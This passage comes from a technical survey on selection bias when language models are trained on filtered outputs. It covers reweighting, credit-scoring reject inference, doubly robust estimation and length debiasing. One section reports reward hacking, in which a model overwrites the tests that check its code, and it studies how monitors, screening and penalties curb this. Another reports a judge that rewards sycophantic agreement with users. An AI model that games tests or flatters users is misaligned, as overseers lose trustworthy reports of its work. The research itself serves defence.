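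Combining several selection rules can also narrow the range. Suppose a second, careless judge filters another 1,000 answers from the same policy to the same prompts and keeps 200 good ones and 300 bad ones, so between 20% and 70% of the policy's answers are good. The true share must lie in both judges' ranges, so it is between 28% and 70%. The careless judge lowers the upper limit by letting 300 bad answers through to the experts. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) shows that when several people make the selection decisions, differences between them tighten the bounds.

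Worst-case bounds are less useful for comparing two policies. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that such bounds on an effect often include zero, in which case they don't show whether the effect is positive or negative. For example, if an old policy and a new one each answer 1,000 prompts, and experts grade only the answers that pass the filter, the bounds may not show which policy is better.

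| Policy | Passing answers | Good among those passing | Range for all 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 400 | 280 (70%) | 28% to 88% |
| New | 440 | 320 (73%) | 32% to 88% |

The new policy could be anywhere from 56 points worse to 60 points better. In 2009 the economist David Lee proposed a narrower comparison, which assumes that the change can turn failures into passes but never passes into failures. Under that assumption, 400 of the new policy's 440 passing answers are for prompts that pass under both policies, and the other 40 are additional. Nobody knows which 40, so Lee's method makes the calculation twice, once without the 40 best answers and once without the 40 worst. Of the remaining 400 answers, 280 (70%) are good if the additional answers were all good, and 320 (80%) are good if they were all bad. The old policy's figure is 70%, so on prompts that pass under both policies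 the new policy is between 0 and 10 points better.

This result does not cover the prompts that fail under the old policy. Its main assumption is also doubtful for language models, because a policy that solves more problems than its predecessor usually fails on a few that the predecessor solved, if only because sampling is random.

### Reject inference in credit scoring

Lenders have faced a version of this problem for decades. They see repayment only for the loans they grant, and they use those records to train the model that screens the next applicants. Methods that infer whether rejected applicants would have repaid are called *reject inference*. These methods should be tested on a random sample of applicants, as *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) explains, but collecting one means lending to people who will probably default.

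Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, used a sample of this kind from Monedo, an online lender that had approved some loans at random. They trained scoring models on ordinary accepted loans, with various corrections, and tested them on the randomly approved ones. The table gives the share of bad loans among the applicants each model would accept, averaged over acceptance rates of 20% to 40%.

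| Training method | Bad loans among those accepted |
|---|---|
| Ignore the rejects | 23.9% |
| Heckman's two-step method | 23.8% |
| Heckman-style model for yes-or-no outcomes | 30.2% |
| Reweight the accepted loans | 23.5% |
| Treat every reject as a bad loan | 31.4% |
| Infer labels for selected rejects | 22.1% |

On Monedo's loan data, Heckman's method hardly improved on ignoring rejected applicants, and the version for yes-or-no outcomes did much worse. Kozodoi and colleagues think this is because Monedo approved loans automatically from recorded data, which left few hidden reasons for selection. In their simulations, Heckman's method beat their own only when staff overrode more than about a fifth of the decisions using information the model lacked. An automated reward filter resembles Monedo's system, so this supports the view that Heckman's correction helps little when the pipeline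 is fully logged.

Their own method, in the last row, adds only a small, carefully chosen set of rejects with inferred labels. Labelling all the rejects removed more of the bias but added so many wrong labels that the models got worse. In simulations, their method recovered about a quarter of the accuracy lost to selection.

Selection did more damage to evaluation than to training. In one simulation, a model tested only on accepted applicants appeared to let through 1.4% bad loans, when the true rate was 21%. The researchers therefore tested models on accepted and rejected applicants together, repeatedly drawing labels for the rejected applicants from rough prior estimates of their risk. On the Monedo data, this cut the typical error in the estimated bad-loan rate from 3.6 points to 1.3. For an average loan of $375, they estimated that better evaluation gained about $29 and better training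 about $3.

The same ranking may hold for language models. A reward model could look far more accurate than it is if experts check it only on accepted outputs. But a trainer can run the proper test much more easily than a lender can, because grading a random rejected answer takes an expert's time but doesn't require anyone to use the answer.

### When only the winners remain

Someone who releases a filtered dataset may leave out the rejected answers. Its users then have less information than an economist applying Heckman's method, whose first step requires the characteristics of people who don't work. If 62.5% of the answers in the file are long, the filter may have favoured length, or the policy may have written that many long answers before filtering. If the policy is public, users can generate new answers and compare their lengths with those in the file. Otherwise they have only the information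 about the selection that the file contains.

Best-of-n reveals more about the policy's outputs than a threshold does, because a threshold removes every output below it, while the winners of small groups include some poor ones. If F is the share of the policy's outputs that score below some value, the share of winners below that value is Fⁿ. For example, if 24% of the winners of best-of-4 score below 5, then about 70% of all outputs do, since 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24. This calculation requires the file to include the rewards, and is exact only if the distribution of rewards is the same for every prompt.

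Economists studied winners of this kind long before language models. In a model that Andrew Roy published in 1951, workers choose whichever occupation pays them most, such as hunting or fishing, so each person's recorded income is a maximum. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Zhou (2025), in *Can SGD Select Good Fishermen?*, examine a difficult version in which the records don't even include the occupation. For a worker with characteristics x, the analyst sees only

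$$y_{\max}=\max_{i}\,\big(x^{\top}w_i+\xi_i\big)$$

where w_i gives the value of each characteristic in occupation i and ξ_i is random noise. The task is to recover every w_i. It is possible if the occupations reward sufficiently different characteristics, which the researchers express as

$$\lVert w_i\rVert^2\;\ge\;c+\max_{j\ne i}\,\lvert w_i^{\top}w_j\rvert$$

for some positive constant c. To see why this helps, consider workers whose characteristics are x = t·w_i for a large t. Their expected income in occupation i exceeds that in any other occupation by at least tc, so nearly all of them choose it, and their incomes reveal what it pays.

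Researchers found the first efficient algorithm for this problem only in 2023. That algorithm and its successor ended with a brute-force search, which became very slow when the analyst wanted a precise answer. Kalavasis and colleagues use such a search only to find a rough starting point, then refine it by gradient descent. Their algorithm's running time still grows faster than exponentially with the number of occupations.

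Among datasets of filtered outputs, the closest match to the theory's setting is one that keeps only the best of several models' answers to each prompt and records its reward but not which model wrote it. The theory shows that such a dataset can still contain enough information to estimate how each model's reward depends on the prompt. This result assumes normally distributed noise and a linear relationship, which may not hold for real rewards.

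### Choosing among two or three

Preference data pose the opposite problem. When a person picks the better of two answers, the data show which one they chose but not how much they valued either. Standard reward models assume that everyone shares one scale of quality. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) instead model people's values with a joint normal distribution, so someone who likes one answer may also tend to like another. They prove that pairwise choices can't reveal these correlations, however many people take part.

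Suppose that answers A and B are both brief and C is detailed, and that people on average value all three equally. Every pairwise comparison then splits 50–50, whether or not the people who like A also like B. Choices among all three answers do reveal the difference. If values for C are independent of the others, all three have the same variance, and r is the correlation between the values of A and B, the share of people who choose C is

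$$P(C\text{ is best})=\frac14+\frac{1}{2\pi}\arcsin\!\Big(\frac{1+r}{2}\Big)$$

With r = 0, each answer gets a third of the choices. With r = 0.8, C gets 43%, because A and B appeal to the same people and split their choices. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that best-of-three choices are enough to recover all the averages and correlations for any number of answers, apart from shifts and changes of scale that don't affect any choice.

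A trainer with only pairwise results therefore can't tell whether a 50–50 split between brief and detailed answers means that people don't care which they get or that two groups disagree strongly, so a filter built on those results would treat the two cases alike. The proof concerns the share of people who prefer each answer in a pair, so it doesn't rule out a cheaper remedy for trainers who can link comparisons to users. Under the same model, several pairwise choices by the same person also give information about which answers that person tends to like together.

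## Reweighting accepted outputs and learning from rejected ones

A trainer who knows how a filter changed the sample can compensate by giving some accepted outputs more weight than others. In the imitation step, giving an output a weight of 2 has the same effect as including it twice. Reweighting can change the proportions of accepted outputs, but it adds no information about the rejected ones.

### Weighting the thousand answers

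Inverse probability weighting gives an output with a 10% chance of passing a weight of 10, because for every such output that passed, about nine others failed. If a(y) is an output's acceptance probability, weights of 1/a(y) cancel the filter exactly on average:

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,a(y)\cdot\frac{1}{a(y)}\,T(y)=\mathbb{E}[T]$$

The table applies these weights to the 1,000-answer example, alongside simpler weights that correct only the mix of lengths.

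| Kind of answer | Kept | Full weight | Weighted total | Length weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, good | 160 | 1.25 | 200 | 0.8 | 128 |
| Long, bad | 90 | 3.33 | 300 | 0.8 | 72 |
| Short, good | 120 | 1.67 | 200 | 1.33 | 160 |
| Short, bad | 30 | 10 | 300 | 1.33 | 40 |
| All | 400 | | 1,000 | | 400 |

The full weights undo the filter. The 30 short, bad answers that slipped through now have 30% of the total weight.

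The length weights bring long answers back to 50% and raise the share of good answers from 70% to 72%. The share rises because 80% of the kept short answers are good, compared with 64% of the long ones. A trainer can calculate these weights without knowing which answers are good. Each weight is the overall pass rate divided by the pass rate for that length, which gives 0.4/0.5 for long answers and 0.4/0.3 for short ones.

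Unequal weights make a sample less informative. The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted answers that would give an average of about the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

It is 375 out of 400 for the length weights and only 218 for the full weights.

For both sets of weights, the trainer chooses a target distribution q(y) and gives each accepted output the weight q(y)/π_sel(y). Inverse probability weighting uses the unfiltered policy as the target. The length weights use a target that keeps the distribution of selected answers within each length and restores only the original proportions of long and short answers.

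The same length weights can also reduce quality. In the hitchhiking version of the example, the filter ignored length but kept the same numbers of long and short answers, so the weights are again 0.8 and 1.33. Here, 84% of the kept long answers are good but only 47% of the short ones are, so weighting lowers the share of good answers from 70% to 65%. A trainer who sees only lengths and pass rates can't tell which case applies.

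If length is rewarded directly, the benefit of length weights grows over repeated rounds. Suppose the trainer recalculates the weights each round and the policy imitates the weighted sample perfectly. Long answers then stay at 50% of the total, whereas without weights they reach 95% after ten rounds. After two rounds, 89% of answers are good with weights, compared with 87% without them.

### Overlap and its cost

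Inverse probability weighting requires *overlap*: every kind of output in the target must have some chance of being accepted. A hard reward threshold never accepts outputs that score below it, so weighting can't recover the unfiltered policy. Weighting by length may still work, because it requires only that some short answers pass.

Best-of-n gives nearly every output some chance of being selected, but that chance is often tiny. An output at the 10th percentile beats the other three in a group of four only 0.1% of the time, so its weight is 1,000 times that of the best outputs. If rewards are continuous, the average squared weight is infinite for any n above 1. An estimate of the policy's original average can therefore vary widely from sample to sample, even when the samples are large.

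Correcting the length mix also becomes less efficient when few of the accepted answers are short. The table shows this for a hypothetical set of 400 accepted answers and a target of half short and half long.

| Short answers kept | Weight of each short answer | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1.33 | 375 |
| 40 | 5 | 144 |
| 20 | 10 | 76 |
| 4 | 50 | 16 |

In the last row, four answers have half the total weight, and the policy would probably learn their wording along with their brevity. Generating more short answers would work better. Exempting a random 5% of outputs from the filter also guarantees overlap and keeps every weight at or below 20. However, the exempt outputs include bad ones, which the trainer may want to use only for measurement.

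### Weights as a filter

Jiang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Weighting Can Help Large Language Models Self-Improve*, chose human-written solutions as the target. They had Llama3-8B write 15 answers to each question and kept those that agreed with the majority. They then compared these answers with a small set of human-written solutions, at most 5% of the size of the training set. Each answer's weight was

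$$w=\frac{\text{average loss on the human-written solutions}}{\text{loss on this answer}}$$

where the loss measures how improbable the original model finds a text. In one version, the researchers discarded the fifth of the answers whose weights were farthest from 1, treating 2 and 1/2 as equally far. In the other, they kept all the answers and multiplied each one's training loss by its weight, with a cap on large weights.

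| Training data | Average accuracy on six datasets |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.1% |
| Majority answers | 34.0% |
| Majority answers, weighted | 34.2% |
| Majority answers, filtered by weight | 40.4% |
| Majority answers, filtered by a separate reward model | 40.4% |

Jiang and colleagues attribute the poor result of weighting to their crude estimate of the weights, which matters less when the weights are used only to rank the answers. Another reason may be that the two versions treat very predictable answers in opposite ways. Under the formula, an answer with half the typical loss has a weight of 2, so it counts double in the weighted version, but the filter is likely to discard it. The experiment therefore isn't a clean comparison of weighting with filtering.

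The filter also removed some wrong answers, because answers with weights far from 1 were generally less accurate. Some correct answers with extreme weights also had faults that a check of the final answer would miss. On school mathematics problems, these answers repeated irrelevant information, skipped essential steps, or reached the right number through wrong reasoning.

### Weights that strengthen selection

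Ordinary imitation of accepted outputs maximises a lower bound on the reinforcement-learning objective. Qin and Springenberg select more strongly and tighten this bound by giving each accepted output the weight q(y)/π₀(y), where π₀ is the original policy and q is a distribution the trainer chooses. The bound approaches the true objective as q approaches the current policy, but the weights then vary more, so the trainer has to limit them.

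At each training step, the trainer takes an accepted output, computes the weight from the output's probability under the current and original models, and multiplies the usual imitation gradient by that weight. This requires keeping a copy of the original model in memory. It also requires the two models' outputs to overlap, because the accepted outputs can't include anything the original model never wrote.

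If q is exactly the current policy π_t, the weighted sample is proportional to

$$\pi_0(y)\,a(y)\cdot\frac{\pi_t(y)}{\pi_0(y)}=\pi_t(y)\,a(y)$$

This is the distribution the trainer would get by sampling again from the current policy and applying the same filter. The weights therefore simulate further rounds of selection without new samples. In a toy problem from Qin and Springenberg, the original policy pulls a lever left or right equally often, and two-thirds of the successful pulls are to the right. A policy trained by ordinary imitation learns to pull right two-thirds of the time, while one trained with the weights learns to pull right every time.

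In the 1,000-answer example, the same weights would raise the share of long answers along with the share of good ones, as repeated rounds did.

With these weights, Qin and Springenberg's model scored 66.7% on AIME 2024 and 64.1% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and did better than a model trained by ordinary imitation of the same data. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reran the method with each token's weight limited to between 0.2 and 1.8. The score on AIME 2024 rose from 11.25 to 17.64, but the score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, fell from 73.94 to 43.92.

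*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) studies a related method that weights each token by the model's current probability for it, which makes tokens the model already favours even more probable. According to the paper, this tightens the bound but lets the policy drift until training becomes unstable. In mathematics, medicine and coding, adding a penalty for moving away from the base model gave better results than the method without the penalty or ordinary fine-tuning.

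### Choosing which outputs to label

Trainers can also correct the reward itself by having experts label some outputs and revising the judge where its scores differ from the experts' labels. A random sample of the policy's outputs can give a good estimate of average quality, but it may contain none of the rare outputs that the judge overrates. If the judge isn't corrected on those outputs, training on its scores can make them common.

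Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, analyse which outputs to label. Let h be gold quality, r the corrected reward, ρ the distribution from which the trainer draws outputs for labelling, and η the strength of the later optimisation. The trained policy falls short of one trained directly on gold quality by at most

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\;\Big[\max_{y,\,\pi'}\frac{\pi'(y)}{\rho(y)}\Big]\;\operatorname{Var}_{\rho}(h-r)$$

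where π′ ranges over the policies that training might produce. The term in brackets measures overlap with those future policies. It is large if some output could become common after training but rarely appears in the sample sent to experts.

Their method, *envelope sampling*, minimises this term. It assigns each output the highest probability that any of the possible policies gives it, then rescales these values to sum to one. In practice, the trainer first optimises a policy against the uncorrected judge and samples outputs from it. A rejection step then keeps a larger fraction of the outputs that this policy rarely produces.

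In one experiment, Qwen3.8-27B answered trivia questions after a user had stated a wrong answer. It could choose only the correct answer or the user's, and it chose the user's 3.1% of the time. The judge rewarded agreement with the user, so optimising against it raised the error rate to 37.7%. The researchers replaced the judge's score with the correct label wherever an answer had one. After optimisation, the error rate was still above 33% with 256 labels on the model's ordinary answers, but 2.1% with 256 labels from envelope sampling. Labelling all 116 possible answers took about 450 draws from the envelope, compared with more than 14,000 from the model.

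In a more realistic experiment, Qwen3-4B wrote clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations, and a judge scored their completeness. The judge overrated notes that contained invented vital signs, such as blood pressure readings. Another model rewrote the judge's instructions after seeing only eight labelled notes, and the researchers then trained Qwen3-4B against the revised judge.

| Model | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality score |
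|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Judge revised using ordinary notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Judge revised using envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

GPT-5.6 Terra supplied the labels and quality scores, so the experiment doesn't show whether physicians would prefer the resulting notes. The theory also assumes that the judge's errors stay within a known limit. Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that a trainer usually can't verify this.

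### Two chances to be right

Weights can be wrong, and so can a model that predicts the missing labels. A *doubly robust* estimate combines the two and is right on average if either one is correct. Suppose there are N outputs and experts grade some of them. Let m(y) be the predicted quality of an output and e(y) the probability that experts grade it, and let A be 1 for a graded output and 0 otherwise. The estimate of average quality is

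$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[m(y_i)+\frac{A_i}{e(y_i)}\big(Q_i-m(y_i)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the prediction, and the second corrects it using the prediction errors on graded outputs. If the predictions are right, these errors average to zero, so wrong weights don't bias the estimate. If the weights are right, the correction removes any bias in the predictions.

For example, suppose a policy writes 500 long answers, of which 60% are good, and 500 short ones, of which 20% are good, so 40% are good overall. Experts grade 100 of the long answers and find 60 good, and grade 25 of the short ones and find 5 good. The plain average of their grades is 52%. In the table, the wrong predictions give every answer a 50% chance of being good, and the wrong grading probabilities are the same for long and short answers.

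| Predictions | Grading probabilities | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 40% |
| Wrong | Right | 40% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 52% |

*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to preference data. The method estimates how often people would prefer a new policy's answers to a reference policy's, using human comparisons between pairs of the reference policy's answers. A preference model predicts the result of each comparison. The correction weights each prediction error by the ratio of an answer's probability under the new policy to its probability under the reference policy.

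The bias in this estimate depends on the product of the errors in the preference model and the reference policy, so it is zero if either is correct. A trainer who generated the answers knows the reference policy exactly. But public preference datasets often mix answers from several models, and a trainer using such a dataset has to estimate the reference policy. Xu and colleagues also assume overlap, which means that no answer is more than some fixed number of times as likely under the new policy as under the reference policy.

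They tested the estimator on generated film reviews, where they knew the new policy's true preference rate was 68.1%. They tried replacing the preference model with random numbers and the reference policy with a different model. When both were wrong, the error was large and barely shrank beyond 800 comparisons. It was much smaller when either was right.

They also trained policies to maximise the estimate and compared them with policies trained by direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. On a summarisation task, GPT-4o preferred their policy's summaries to those from seven variants of DPO in 57.5% to 98.5% of comparisons. On general instructions, their method performed about as well as the DPO variants designed for noisy labels. Double robustness protects the estimate of what annotators prefer, so even a perfect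 estimate will include a preference for long answers if annotators favour them for their length.

In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) use many cheap labels from an AI judge and a few from people. They have the judge label the human-labelled pairs too, and calculate the DPO loss on those pairs with each set of labels. The difference between the two losses estimates the judge's bias, and they subtract it from the loss on the large AI-labelled set.

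If different models wrote the answers in the two sets, the method weights each human-labelled pair by how much more likely it would be in the AI-labelled set. This weight is the product of the two answers' ratios, so two ratios of 5 give a weight of 25. The method therefore requires the answers in the two sets to overlap. It also requires human labels that reflect the preferences the trainer wants. On sentiment, summarisation and dialogue tasks, its performance came close to that of training on the whole dataset with only human labels.

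The gain over using only the small human set depends on how often the judge agrees with people. Suppose the judge picks the longer answer in 70% of a very large number of pairs, while people would pick it in 55%. With 400 human-labelled pairs, the estimate from human labels alone has a standard error of 2.5 points. The corrected estimate has a standard error of 1.8 points if the judge and people disagree on 15% of pairs, the lowest rate possible here. If they disagree on 25%, the standard error is 2.4 points, so the AI labels add almost nothing.

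### What rejected solutions reveal

Suppose 100 solutions pass an answer check and 100 fail, and a pointless step appears in 30 of the accepted solutions and 60 of the rejected ones. The accepted solutions alone show only that 30% of them include the step. The full set shows that solutions with the step pass 33% of the time, while those without it pass 64% of the time. Filtering out the rejected solutions lowers the step's frequency from 45% to 30%, but a policy that imitates the accepted ones will still include the step in 30% of its own solutions.

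Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, studied this problem in models with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote new mathematics problems with solutions, and the researchers trained a smaller model on them. They had the trained model write its own solutions and used the correct ones to train a fresh copy of the base model. This was as effective as doubling the number of problems. The smaller model's solutions were more probable under the base model than those from GPT-4 and Gemini, which probably made them easier to learn from.

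Adding more correct solutions to the same problems eventually stopped helping, and on GSM8K it made the model worse. The researchers attribute this to faulty steps that the answer check missed. One problem was to find how much more money Betty needs for a $100 wallet. A solution with the correct answer, $5, also included the statement that she needs 100 × 2 = 200 dollars in total. To test this explanation, the researchers inserted steps that usually led to wrong answers into correct solutions. Although all these solutions had correct final answers, a model trained on them did worse than the model that had generated them.

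Rejected solutions helped when the researchers used them to find the step that went wrong. A step's value, or *advantage*, is the change it makes to the chance of success:

$$A(\text{step})=P(\text{correct}\mid\text{solution up to and including this step})-P(\text{correct}\mid\text{solution before it})$$

If a solution has a 60% chance of ending correctly before a step and 10% after it, the step's advantage is −50 points. The researchers estimated these chances by having the model finish each partial solution several times. In each wrong solution, they found the first step with the lowest chance of success. They then used DPO to make the solution up to that step less likely relative to a correct solution.

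This training worked as well as training on only the original correct solutions to eight times as many problems. Also looking for low-value steps in correct solutions improved the results further. Pairing whole correct solutions with whole wrong ones didn't improve on ordinary fine-tuning. This pairing rewards every step in a correct solution and penalises every step in a wrong one, even though many steps in wrong solutions are sound.

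The method depends on accurate estimates of each step's value. If the model usually recovers from a pointless step, its continuations will end correctly and the step will look useful, so training may reinforce it. In a simpler task of finding paths through a graph, the method gave no benefit when the starting model had already memorised its training examples.

### Penalise or screen out?

Training against rejected outputs can also damage a model, because it can lower their log-probability without limit. According to *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, removing these outputs prevents catastrophic failure but keeps the policy closer to the one that generated the samples, so the trainer has to resample sooner to keep improving it.

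The choice also matters when a monitor flags outputs that cheat. The trainer can screen these outputs out, as rejection-sampling fine-tuning does with everything it rejects, or penalise them. Suppose a GRPO group of 16 responses has four honest correct ones, four that pass by cheating and eight wrong ones. Without a monitor, each cheating response gets a weight of +1. Screening reduces this weight to zero. A penalty that cancels the reward for passing lowers it to −0.58, the same as for a wrong response.

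*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026) compares such methods on Qwen3-4B. In the paper's coding environment, the model can overwrite the tests that check its program. The best methods kept cheating from rising significantly and matched the performance of a model trained where cheating was impossible.

In early results from the coding environment, the original model cheated in 0.09% of its answers, but after 200 steps of GRPO without a monitor it cheated in about 79%. With a perfect monitor, cheating stayed near zero under a penalty and reached 0.9% under screening. The monitor flagged only programs that could not pass without overwriting the tests. Correct programs that also overwrote the tests remained in the training data, and this behaviour became more common. As in the experiment with honest solutions, removing every successful cheat left a related behaviour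 in the sample.

Imperfect monitors made the difference between screening and a penalty larger. The cheating rate exceeded 20% in four runs with screening and one with a penalty. But at the same monitor accuracy, screening preserved 2.3 points more coding ability. A false alarm under screening only removes an honest answer, while under a penalty it trains the model against that answer.

A penalty can also be too small. Passing the tests earned 3 points, correct formatting earned 0.5, and a detected cheat lost 3. If the monitor caught 90% of cheats, a cheating response earned 0.5 when caught and 3.5 when missed, an average of 0.8. An honest but wrong answer earned only 0.5, so the model still gained by cheating on problems it couldn't solve. Cheating became common in one such run. At that catch rate, a penalty of more than about 3.3 would have removed the advantage.

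## Removing a trait from the selection rule

A trainer can change the reward or the selection rule so that an output gains nothing from having the trait, rather than keep the reward and compensate afterwards by reweighting. Several methods do this, and each requires an assumption about how the trait relates to gold quality that the rewards alone can't confirm.

### Subtracting what the trait predicts

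The simplest correction regresses the reward on the trait and keeps the residual, the part of the reward that the trait doesn't predict:

$$r'(y)=r(y)-b\,\big(T(y)-\bar T\big),\qquad b=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(r,T)}{\operatorname{Var}(T)}$$

Econometricians call this partialling out. The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem shows that removing a variable's contribution this way from both the outcome and the other predictors is equivalent to including that variable in the regression.

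In the 1,000-answer example, we can treat the acceptance probability as the reward. Long answers pass 50% of the time and short ones 30%, so b is 0.2. The correction lowers every long answer's acceptance probability by 0.1 and raises every short answer's by 0.1. The filter then keeps 400 answers that are 50% long and 70% good, as the trainer wanted.

The filter that ignored length has the same pass rates, so the trainer calculates the same correction. With this filter, the correction lowers the share of good answers to 65%, as the length weights did.

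The difference between the two cases is *omitted-variable bias*. A regression on length alone also gives length the credit for any quality that goes with it:

$$b=b_T+b_Q\,\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(Q,T)}{\operatorname{Var}(T)}$$

Here b_T is the direct effect of length on acceptance, and b_Q is the effect of quality. If the filter rewards length and long answers are no more likely to be good, b = 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.2. If the filter does not reward length but long answers are 40 percentage points more likely to be good, b = 0 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The total is the same in both cases, but only b_T should be subtracted.

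A trainer could estimate b_T by including quality in the regression, which requires gold labels on a random sample of outputs. The trainer could also rewrite each output to change its length and score it again, as RATE does, provided that the rewriter's other changes cancel out.

### Curves and bands

A straight line fits poorly if the reward rises with length up to a point and then levels off. Zeyu Huang and colleagues proposed a calibration that uses local regression instead. It estimates the average reward at each length from outputs of similar length, then subtracts that average. This method doesn't require the curve to have a particular shape, but it still assumes that average quality is the same at every length.

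The trainer can also sort the outputs into length bands and select the best ones within each band. This requires no regression, and rewards in different bands need not be comparable. The bands must be narrow because the reward can still favour longer outputs within a band, and each band must contain some outputs worth keeping. Selection is also weaker when a band contains few outputs. If two of four outputs are long and two are short, the better one of each pair averages 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 0.66 for the best two of all four.

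Whether bands help depends on why long outputs score higher. Suppose half of the outputs are long and their average reward is one standard deviation higher than that of the short ones. The table shows the average quality of the kept outputs, in standard deviations above the overall mean.

| Reason for the higher rewards | Keep the top 10% overall | Keep the top 10% of each band |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers are better | 1.96 | 1.76 |
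| The reward favours length | 1.59 | 1.76 |

In both cases, the trainer sees the same rewards, and 87% of the outputs kept by the overall rule are long.

### Pairs that differ only in the trait

A trainer can also teach the model directly that a trait doesn't matter, using pairs of equally good answers that differ only in that trait. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) call such pairs *ties* and add them to the comparisons used for DPO. They make a tie by editing the preferred answer in an existing comparison, and they label each version the winner half the time.

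Ordinary comparisons teach a model to rely on a spurious trait when the trait is more common in winning answers or accompanies the qualities that make answers win. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't fix either problem. Ties avoid both problems because the answers are equally good and each version wins equally often.

In a simplified model where the policy's preferences are linear in a set of features, a tie changes the parameters in proportion to

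$$\frac{\beta}{2}\tanh\!\Big(\frac{m}{2}\Big)\,d$$

where d is the difference in the spurious features, m is how strongly the policy already prefers one version to the other, and β is the strength of the penalty for leaving the original policy. If m is zero, the tie teaches the model nothing. Moya and colleagues therefore select the ties with the largest m in absolute value, which takes only a pass through the model for each answer. If the feature differences follow a suitable normal distribution, the expected benefit of a tie is proportional to m tanh(m/2). A tie with m = 2 is then worth about 12 times as much as one with m = 0.5.

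In linear models, neural networks and language models, selected ties reduced reliance on the spurious trait about as much as a larger number of randomly chosen ties. However, the method assumes that the edit leaves quality unchanged. If shortening an answer removes a necessary step, a good model should strongly prefer the original, so selecting for large m would favour the pairs with faulty edits.

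### When the trait carries information

Length often correlates with quality, so removing its influence reduces how much selection improves quality. Suppose a reward measures quality perfectly and quality has a correlation of 0.5 with length. Keeping the top 10% of samples by reward raises average quality by 1.755 standard deviations. If the trainer first subtracts the part of the reward that length predicts, the gain falls to 1.52.

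*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) measures this drawback for two length corrections and a new method. The new method finds neurons whose activity correlates with traits such as length, bold text or exclamation marks, and fixes each neuron's activity at its median value. The table shows how often the reward model FsfairX chose the better of two answers on the benchmark RM-Bench.

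| Correction | Better answer has more styling | Worse answer has more styling | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Fixed penalty per character | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Local regression on length | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| Neurons fixed at their medians | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

Local regression gained 30 points where styling was misleading and lost 29 where styling agreed with quality. The neuron method avoided this trade-off in FsfairX mainly because it changed very little.

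On another benchmark, RewardBench, the gain from local regression clearly outweighed the loss. Accuracy rose from 77.9% to 86.0% on pairs where the better answer was shorter, and fell only from 95.1% to 93.5% on pairs where it was longer. The net effect of a correction therefore depends on how strongly the reward favours length and how often length and quality agree, and both vary between sets of prompts.

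Shinoda and colleagues then used the rewards to choose training pairs for DPO. Correcting the rewards with local regression made Gemma-2-9B's answers about a fifth shorter. Their win rate against GPT-4 Turbo's answers fell from 58.6% to 51.3%, but their length-adjusted win rate rose from 55.3% to 60.6%. The two win rates give different amounts of credit for length, so we can't use them to determine how much credit length should get.

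Methods that separate a reward model's internal representation into causal and spurious parts face the same problem. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves that one can recover the factors that are independent of a measured trait if the trait varies enough and affects the text in enough ways. But if the measured trait is length, a reward based only on those factors would ignore any aspect of quality that depends on length.

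They also prove a result for unmeasured traits, using scores from several annotators. The result requires that every annotator respond to all the real aspects of quality and that no spurious trait influence every annotator. If every annotator likes long answers, the method treats length as part of quality.

### Reward bias substitution

Reducing a reward's reliance on one trait can also change other traits. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) study such corrections in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They use the title phrase for cases where a correction moves optimisation pressure onto correlated traits instead of removing it.

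One way to classify a correction is to compare a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward. If gold quality rises and spurious traits other than the one being removed stay the same, the correction succeeded. If quality rises but another spurious trait shifts, the success is contaminated. If another spurious trait shifts and quality doesn't rise, the result is bias substitution, which is harmful if quality falls. If quality falls and no other spurious trait shifts, the trainer has overcorrected.

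Developers usually test a corrected reward on a fixed set of answers, such as a benchmark. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated from such a set can always distinguish these outcomes, even if the set includes the gold quality of every answer. Their proof uses a reward that adds three traits, which we can call length, confidence and quality. The trainer wants only quality, and the correction subtracts length. The three traits are independent in the test set, so the corrected reward no longer depends on length but depends on the other two as before.

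The trained policy, however, starts from its own distribution of answers. Suppose that the traits are normally distributed with a variance of 1, and that training maximises reward minus β times the distance from the starting policy. Training then raises each trait's average by its covariance with the reward, divided by β. The correction therefore changes the final average of any trait by

$$-\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\text{trait},\,\text{length})}{\beta}$$

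where the covariance is among the starting policy's own answers. The test set contains no information about this covariance. The table applies the formula to four starting policies, with β = 1.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
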